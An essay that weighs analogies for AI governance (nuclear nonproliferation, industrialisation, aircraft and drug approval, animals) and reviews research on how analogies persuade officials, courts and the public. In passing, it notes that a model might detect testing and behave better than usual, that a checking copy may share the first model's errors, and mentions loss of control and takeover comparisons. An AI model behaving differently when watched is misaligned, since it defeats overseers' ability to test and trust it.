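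The argument that nonproliferation will work for AI because it worked for weapons fails for any model whose weights are already public. A narrower version still holds for training new leading models, because few companies make the chips this requires. But that version weakens with time, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI, whereas physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs.

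Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks critics overstate their importance, because the comparison can be useful without close similarity. It provides concepts such as deterrence, and warnings such as the fate of the Baruch Plan. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy. This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI agency would work because the International Atomic Energy Agency does. Most of the work Hatz reviews on the proposed agency stresses how different the two cases are.

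### A bomb or an industrial revolution

In early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label could stop military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. The technology analyst Ben Thompson defended the government's reasoning by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. If a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company" (quoted in Gruber, 2026). As Wiblin explains, the argument's premise comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has publicly compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons.

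The journalist Derek Thompson makes a similar point. He observes that people use the nuclear analogy to argue for export controls, government attention and international cooperation, but rarely for taking AI out of private hands, though he thinks it very clearly supports that conclusion. He is right that people can't accept an analogy only where it suits them, but they can accept it for some conclusions and not others if they show that those conclusions depend on different features. For example, export controls on chips depend on a bottleneck in supply, while state ownership of nuclear weapons depended on more than that.

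The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI is more like industrialisation than like a bomb, because it has thousands of uses across the economy. In his account, free societies responded to industrialisation by regulating particular dangerous uses, not by letting governments requisition factories. He wants the same for AI, with bans on destructive uses such as cyberattacks and limits on what governments may do with it. In a conversation excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI*, he says that a bomb is a self-contained technology, whereas no single machine "is the industrial revolution".

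As Patel points out, a state monopoly on nuclear weapons had little effect on the rest of the economy, because businesses and hospitals had no use for them. A government with the same control over AI would have power over every business that relied on it. Patel also worries that a future leader could stretch vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish a company whose model refused an order. This is a good reason not to model the ownership of AI on that of nuclear weapons, however dangerous AI turns out to be.

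But his account of industrialisation leaves out the power that free societies did give governments over factories, mostly within legal limits or in emergencies. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 sent inspectors into textile mills to enforce limits on children's working hours. During the Second World War the American government ordered carmakers to stop making cars for civilians. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Patel says officials threatened to use against Anthropic, still lets the president direct private production.

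A laboratory can also test a particular AI model before anyone uses it, and the result applies to every exact copy, whereas no inspector could examine the industrial revolution. The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues, much as Patel does, that no set of laws can control an industrial revolution. That may be true of everything people will do with AI, but it doesn't rule out a law requiring tests of the few models at the frontier.

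Others use the same comparison to play down self-improvement. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, told Patel that talk of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Raw power did grow enormously, but as part of a much wider change. This is a fair warning against explaining everything by one quantity. But it doesn't rule out that AI research will keep accelerating, because AI, unlike engines, already does part of the research that produces its successors.

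### What approval before use depends on

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei now says current models are most like cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposes a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Independent experts would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block or reverse its release. The rules would apply to his own company, though they could also burden smaller rivals.

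Approval before use works for aircraft and medicines because of several features that general AI models have only in part.

| Feature | Airliner | Medicine | General AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | Manufacturer builds every aircraft to one approved design | Every pill contains the same substance | Weights can stay fixed, but users add tools, instructions and further training |
| Known use | Flying within set limits | Treating a named condition, though doctors may prescribe it for others | Almost anything a user asks |
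| Measurable failure | Crash, fire or loss of control | Death, side effects or no benefit | Clear for some dangers, hard to define for others |
| Accident data | Decades of flights and investigations | Trials, then reports from patients and doctors | Plenty on everyday errors, almost none on the worst risks |

The lack of a known use looks like the biggest obstacle. A trial of a blood-pressure drug can measure blood pressure, but nobody can list everything people will do with a chatbot. Amodei's proposal partly avoids this problem by testing for specific dangers instead of uses, limited to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. A model that passed would not be safe for every purpose, just as an approved airliner isn't safe in the hands of an untrained pilot.

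Testing is a harder problem, because even a long run of successes is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is one in 1,000. The trial therefore rules out higher rates with 95 percent confidence. In general, *n* tests without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*. A company that tried three million requests on a model without getting a dangerous answer could rule out rates above one in a million. At a billion requests a day, the model might still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

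That calculation is also valid only if the tests resemble real use. Attackers will keep rewording a request until one version works, whereas patients don't look for the most harmful dose of a medicine. Unlike a drug, a model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Aircraft engineers can't rely on testing alone either. Under American rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by flying would require about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take the world's airliners decades, so engineers calculate the risk instead. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This works because engineers know how often the parts fail and can stop one failure from causing another. Nobody has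 comparable failure rates for the internal parts of an AI model, and a second copy of the model that checks the first one's work may make the same mistake.

Aircraft approval still sometimes fails. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft and left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, for 20 months in the United States. A government could similarly shut down an AI model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it couldn't recall one that thousands of people had already downloaded, so checking those models before release matters much more.

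Even a check before release comes too late for risks that arise while AI companies use a new model in their own research. Some researchers in Hatz's review therefore recommend oversight during development as well as at release. They also recommend adopting a principle from nuclear safety, under which developers would have to show that certain risks are below agreed limits and regulators would not have to prove danger.

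Medicine regulators put the burden of proof on the manufacturer because they assume that a new drug may well not work or may have serious side effects. Experience supports this assumption, as about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. AI models have no comparable record of failure, so the reasoning only partly applies to them. The case for making AI companies prove safety has to rest on how bad a failure could be.

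Caution can also do harm. Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, and he wants those regulators to prepare for faster progress. An AI model held back that long would be obsolete by the time it was approved. Nuclear energy, which the Financial Times article also listed, is a mixed example. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that the United States built no new nuclear power plants between 1978 and 2023, apart from finishing some it had already started. Regulation was only one cause, along with rising costs and slower growth in demand. But coal supplied much of the electricity instead, and air pollution from coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has.

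### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

People who warn about AI also compare it to things other than technologies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that building AI is a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Geoffrey Hinton has compared an AI takeover to nuclear war, in which everyone loses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers the comparison to an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain once it escapes. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has compared building AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that may tear its owners' faces off when it grows up.

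In 2024 another AI researcher, Matthew Barnett, collected these examples and several more, and objected to most of them. (He later co-founded Mechanize with Besiroglu, so he has a commercial interest in AI's progress.) He accepts that a comparison can explain an idea or show that something is possible, but objects that these comparisons are used in place of a detailed account of how AI systems behave. They give listeners a vivid picture and the often mistaken impression that someone has a credible model behind it.

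Barnett also thinks people choose the comparisons for their effect. He asks why those who liken AI to an animal that people raise pick a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. People who expect AI to pursue the wrong goals often point out that evolution selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. They could have compared AI training with how one person learns over a lifetime, which is less alarming. Barnett would prefer direct arguments about AI. If people do use past cases, he wants them to collect all the relevant ones and work out how often each outcome occurred.

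Barnett received some good replies. One critic pointed out that his alternative had the same weakness. Barnett expected AI systems to fit into society gradually, under growing oversight, and called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. But he offered no detailed model of future AI either, whereas an explicit analogy at least lets other people see the reasoning and attack it. Another critic said that most people need something concrete to think with, and suggested presenting two rival analogies together and explaining where AI lies between them. This critic noted that Cotra's interviewer had done something similar by asking whether AI might be more like a tool such as Google Maps. Barnett answered that this comparison was easy to reject because informed optimists don't think of AI that way.

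Dogs are safe to live with largely because people bred them for friendliness over thousands of years, which nobody did with chimpanzees. AI developers also select for good behaviour, so in this respect AI is more like a dog. However, breeders could see how dogs behaved in ordinary life, whereas developers select mainly on behaviour in training and tests, and a capable system may behave differently elsewhere. Dogs are also much less capable than their owners. Neither animal is a reliable guide to AI, but comparing them raises a question researchers can study directly, which is how well a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence on this than any animal, because it shows that training doesn't reliably produce good behaviour and that tests can catch some of the failures.

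### When a rival comparison refutes the first

The golden retriever comparison shows that knowing people raised an animal is not enough to predict how it will behave, though it doesn't refute the chimpanzee comparison. Anyone who relied on that feature alone needs a better argument, including the optimist who chose the dog. When two comparisons share equally relevant features with AI and lead to opposite conclusions, neither settles which conclusion is right.

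A counter-analogy can do more if it shows why the original case turned out as it did. The history of encryption suggests that controls on uranium worked partly because nobody can copy uranium. People can copy a model's weights, which refutes the claim that governments could recall a released model as they might recover stolen uranium. The encryption comparison helps by drawing attention to copying, but someone who had never heard of the encryption dispute could have made the same objection.

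Many comparisons presented as rivals are compatible. The nuclear comparison can be right about competition between states, the aircraft comparison about testing before release, and the industrial comparison about how many businesses will depend on AI. Ben Thompson and Patel do disagree, because Thompson thinks the state must have the final say over the most powerful models and Patel thinks that would be dangerous. Neither the nuclear nor the industrial comparison can settle their disagreement, but both men also make arguments that need no analogy. Thompson argues that voters choose the government but nobody elected Anthropic's managers, a point that Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* takes up. Patel answers that elected governments also abuse power.

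## Why weak comparisons persuade and how they enter law

When Matthew Barnett complains about the chimpanzee and alien analogies, he assumes that vivid comparisons change people's minds. Experiments suggest that they do, though usually not by much. The bigger danger may come later, when a legislature or court relies on a weak comparison to make a decision that applies to everyone else.

### From memory to prediction

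The leading psychological account of analogy is structure-mapping theory, which Gentner first set out in 1983. According to the theory, people match two cases by the relations within each, such as one event causing another, even if the things involved look nothing alike. A senator who compares AI with social media, as Richard Blumenthal did, would go through these steps:

1. The senator retrieves a familiar case from memory, here social media.
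2. The senator aligns the two cases. AI companies correspond to Facebook and chatbot users to Facebook's users, and in both cases millions of people adopt a product before Congress passes a law about it.
3. The senator projects what is missing. In the source, Congress's delay led to harm. The target has a delay but no known outcome yet, so the senator infers that this delay will lead to harm too.
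4. The senator evaluates the result. Each part of one case should correspond to only one part of the other. The inference shouldn't contradict anything known about AI, and it should help with the question at hand.

A bad argument can go through all four steps smoothly. The checks in the last step cover the match and the target, so they can miss a mistake about the source. If something other than delay caused the harm from social media, a senator's argument could pass every check without the senator noticing the mistake. People also prefer causally connected matches to lists of separate resemblances. This is often sensible, since a prior association is usually causal too, but a speaker can tell a neat causal story without any evidence for it.

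A closer match can even make the conclusion less likely. Antarctica's microbes are used to argue for life on Mars, and Antarctica is more like today's cold Mars than the warmer Mars of the past, but life is less likely on the cold Mars. Structure-mapping can still be right about how people think, since Gentner warns that an analogy's inferences may be wrong.

People also often fail to think of a useful comparison, even when they already know it. In experiments published in 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Roughly one student in ten found it without help. Other students first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down several roads at once. Only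 about three in ten of them solved the problem on their own, but most could once the experimenters told them to use the story.

Critics objected that people produce plenty of analogies when they want to persuade someone rather than recall a story from a laboratory. Gentner describes a 2015 study that tested this with popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. The researchers asked them to argue a point about a new situation with the same underlying structure as one of the films. Seventy percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it didn't.

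This may help explain why senators thought of social media in 2023. People use social media and chatbots on the same screens, and some of the same companies make both. Recombinant DNA looks nothing like software, so it comes to mind less easily, though it is a better precedent for writing rules before anyone has been hurt. Surface likeness can still be useful, because things that look alike often work alike. Experts also get better at recalling cases by their structure.

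### Lessons of past wars

Even irrelevant similarities can influence advice. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They rated players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. He then asked 42 political science students what the United States should do about an imaginary international crisis. One version contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees in boxcars, and another contained reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response. An experiment with so few students can show that the effect exists but not how large it is.

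Larger experiments on real disputes have found less effect. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, tested whether the supposed lessons of history change people's predictions. In their first two experiments, participants read that the Second World War happened either because the Allies had treated Germany too harshly at Versailles in 1919 or because they had given in to Hitler at Munich in 1938. They then read that American policy on Iran's nuclear programme was either tough or conciliatory, and estimated how Iran would behave. If they applied the lesson, the Versailles readers should have expected worse behaviour from Iran under a tough policy, and the Munich readers under a conciliatory one.

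This is roughly what happened among 132 students, most of them Belgian. On a scale from −100 to 100, expectations of Iran were about 20 points lower under the tough policy among students who had read about Versailles, and about 4 points higher among those who had read about Munich. Among 392 British adults, expectations were 6 or 7 points lower under the tough policy whichever text they had read, so on average the lesson made no difference. Across all four experiments, the effect was 0.08 standard deviations, or about 3 points on the Iran scale. The effect was three times as large among people who knew relatively little about the current dispute.

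A comparison seems to work better when a leader uses it to justify a decision. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024), Blair, Lendway and Schwartz ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans, who read about a president choosing a course of action abroad. Adding a historical analogy raised belief that the president had chosen the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points. But other rational justifications, such as expert advice, worked just as well, and only appeals to intuition did worse. Listeners probably respond to an analogy partly because it sounds like a reason, which would help explain why weak analogies succeed.

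Officials can persuade themselves in the same way. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified records and interviews to study how President Lyndon Johnson's advisers chose to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. He found that they relied on analogies in private as well as in public, above all on the Korean War. This was evidence against the sceptics' view that leaders pick a policy first and add the history for the public. The advisers took Korea to show that American troops could save a country from communist attack, but that going too far could bring in China. In Khong's view, this explains why Johnson chose ground troops and gradual bombing over withdrawal or an all-out air campaign.

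In October 1964 George Ball, a senior State Department official, wrote a long memo listing differences between the Korean and Vietnam wars. South Korea had a stable government and the backing of the United Nations, and it had faced an open invasion. None of this was true of South Vietnam, and Ball thought France's defeat there in 1954 was a better guide. His colleagues were not persuaded. Khong's account can't show what Johnson would have done if nobody had mentioned Korea, because Johnson also feared that losing Vietnam would ruin him politically. But it shows that experienced people kept a comparison they favoured after someone had pointed out critical differences.

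### Beasts, viruses and companions

In the best-known experiments on metaphor and policy, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) had people read a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city and suggest what to do. Among people who read that crime was a beast, 71 percent proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police. Among those who read that it was a virus, 54 percent did, and more proposed dealing with causes such as poverty. Hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence on their answer. As Maas points out in *AI is Like…*, most people who read the virus version still favoured enforcement, so the metaphor changed the size of the majority but didn't reverse it.

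Later studies of the finding have had mixed results. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, adding a version of the report with no metaphor. They found no effect of the metaphor and concluded that just reading about crime made people favor enforcement more. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had changed since their first study, and they found an effect again with updated questions. A single word can probably influence some people on some questions, but a 17-point difference can't be relied on.

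Experiments on AI have also found mostly modest effects. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. The average rating was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 among the other participants.

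Trust showed the opposite pattern, with the tool group rating its trust in the models' answers highest, at 4.77, and the companion group lowest, at 4.31. Calling AI "just a tool" may therefore make people trust its answers more than calling it a friend does. In a second experiment with 604 people nine months later, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

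Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of wording alone. They gave Americans seven or eight pages that described AI in either human-like or plain terms. For example, one version said nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. They measured 13 opinions, including who is to blame for harm and whether people could lose control of AI. The evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions on 12 of the opinions and was inconclusive on the other.

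A separate group of 97 people became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing after reading articles about AI catastrophes. One article said AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Since the articles also made direct arguments about danger, the experiment can't show how much that comparison contributed.

Framing can affect trust as well. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) showed 862 Germans a news article about a medical chatbot. Readers trusted AI more when the article emphasised progress instead of risk, and describing the chatbot as precise and objective increased their trust further. The researchers call these effects "modest but systematic".

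There is less evidence on support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulating AI, but those messages did not compare AI with anything. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing a comparison. It found that people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported AI more than people who read one presenting it as Pandora's box.

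We learn only a little more from the metaphors people choose for themselves. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), these metaphors explained an extra 3 percent of the variation in trust in AI and 2 percent of the variation in willingness to adopt it. Even that may overstate their influence, because someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief. A flattering metaphor can also make people judge an AI less favourably once they have used it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), 260 people used an assistant that was described in different ways but always behaved the same. They judged it more favourably when the description had led them to expect less competence.

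None of these experiments measured how a comparison with electricity or the atom bomb, on its own, affects support for a law. A comparison that voters hear from a politician for years could have a larger effect. On present evidence, though, hearing a metaphor once doesn't change most people's opinion of AI.

### From invention to court ruling

A comparison can influence policy without changing public opinion, because relatively few people design technologies, write laws and decide cases. Maas distinguishes five stages at which this can happen, and the table lists his examples.

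| Stage | What a comparison can affect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Which ideas attract engineers and investors | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1 |
| Study of impacts | Which researchers get involved | The analogy between software code and legal texts helped legal scholars to study code |
| Regulatory agenda | Which problems politicians notice | A focus on gruesome injuries helped the campaign against blinding lasers, but worked less well against "killer robots" |
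| Policymaking | Which harms and remedies officials consider | Early debates about nanotechnology drew on asbestos and genetically modified organisms |
| Laws and rulings | Which existing rules apply | Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to combatants, child soldiers and animals, with different legal results |

Several of these examples are other scholars' interpretations, not measured effects. Engineers might have stayed with electric cars whatever anyone called them. The last two stages are easier to check, because laws and rulings leave a written record.

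For example, when the European Commission drafted the EU's AI Act in 2021, it borrowed heavily from EU law on the safety of products such as lifts and toys. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, which made sense for software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT, which appeared later, had no single purpose, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024. Maas warns that treating AI as a product can also lead regulators to overlook risks that arise during development, and harms to fundamental rights that don't look like harms to a consumer.

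The EU was lucky that ChatGPT arrived while its AI Act was still a draft. Once a comparison is part of a statute or a precedent, people may keep relying on it after the reasons for it have gone. Maas quotes a warning from Crootof and Ard that an analogy chosen to solve an immediate problem may establish "an understanding with dangerous and long-lasting implications".

A weak comparison can stay in law for decades, as it did in American law on wiretapping. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed federal agents to tap a suspect's telephone without a warrant because they had not entered his property. The majority reasoned that the wires outside were no more part of his house than the highways they ran along. In dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis compared a telephone call to a sealed letter, which officers did need a warrant to open. His analogy was better because it relied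 on the similarity that matters, which is that other people can't freely listen to a call or read a sealed letter. But lower courts had to follow the majority, and the Supreme Court didn't overrule the decision until 1967.

### Why courts and officials keep using them

Judges can't simply give up analogies, because courts are supposed to treat like cases alike and must decide disputes about new technologies even if no legislature has considered them. According to Maas, extending an existing rule is often easier than writing a new one. In international law, a new rule may require years of treaty negotiation. Extending a rule also lets people agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Two judges who disagree about why free speech matters can still agree that a web page deserves the same protection as a pamphlet.

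Officials rely on the past for similar reasons. Blair and colleagues quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, who called historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers". An official facing a crisis has little direct evidence about how it will end, but earlier crises at least suggest what could go wrong.

Rejecting a comparison can also do harm. Maas recounts that Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the analogy between people and machines on ideological grounds. Soviet scientists came to see computers only as "tools to think with", and research on machines that might think for themselves suffered. The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "artificial intelligence" until 1987.

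A law that avoids explicit comparisons still has this problem, because courts often read legal terms in their ordinary sense. A judge may therefore understand "frontier AI" differently from the engineers who use the phrase.

This is a strong defence of using analogies, but it doesn't excuse careless ones. A court can reduce the risk of entrenchment by stating which features its comparison depends on. In *Reno v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court explained why the internet was unlike broadcasting, so later readers can see which of its reasons no longer hold. The highway comparison in *Olmstead* gave later courts much less to check.

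### Comparing cases before choosing one

Comparing several past cases with one another is the practice with the most evidence behind it. In a 1999 experiment, Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Gentner gave management students two negotiation cases that illustrated the same strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as students who read them separately. A 2013 meta-analysis of 57 experiments on learning from cases, by Louis Alfieri and colleagues, found that learners who compared cases did better by half a standard deviation on average. Comparison draws attention to the structure the cases share and away from details specific to one.

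Those studies measured learning, but in 2007 Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a similar practice on forecasting. They asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time, little better than guessing. Others had to list similar past cases, rate how similar each was, and say how each had turned out. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers, and 46 percent of these forecasts were right. The figure rose to 60 percent for experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have been better forecasters anyway, so the gain doesn't prove that a second case helps.

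Learning about the target should help too, since the lessons of Munich and Versailles had the most influence on people who knew little about the current dispute. For AI, even a short definition may help. In a pilot survey of 250 people, described in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), participants understood AI better after reading one sentence that defined it as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. But everyone read some version of the definition, so part of the improvement could have come from answering the same questions twice.

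The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May advised officials to write down the likenesses and differences between a past case and the present one before making a decision. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In a 1984 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues gave people studies of the death penalty to assess. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little good, but they became less biased when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Listing differences may work in a similar way, by making people consider how their favoured comparison could be wrong. As Ball's memo showed, a list from one dissenter may not be enough, so everyone involved should probably write their own before committing to a comparison.

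Structure-mapping theory also suggests listing what matters about AI before looking for a past case to compare it with. According to Gentner, once people have aligned two cases, they easily notice differences between matching parts but more easily miss a feature with no counterpart. Someone who starts from the printing press will see that AI produces text faster, but may not think of AI's contribution to AI research, because nothing about the press corresponds to it.
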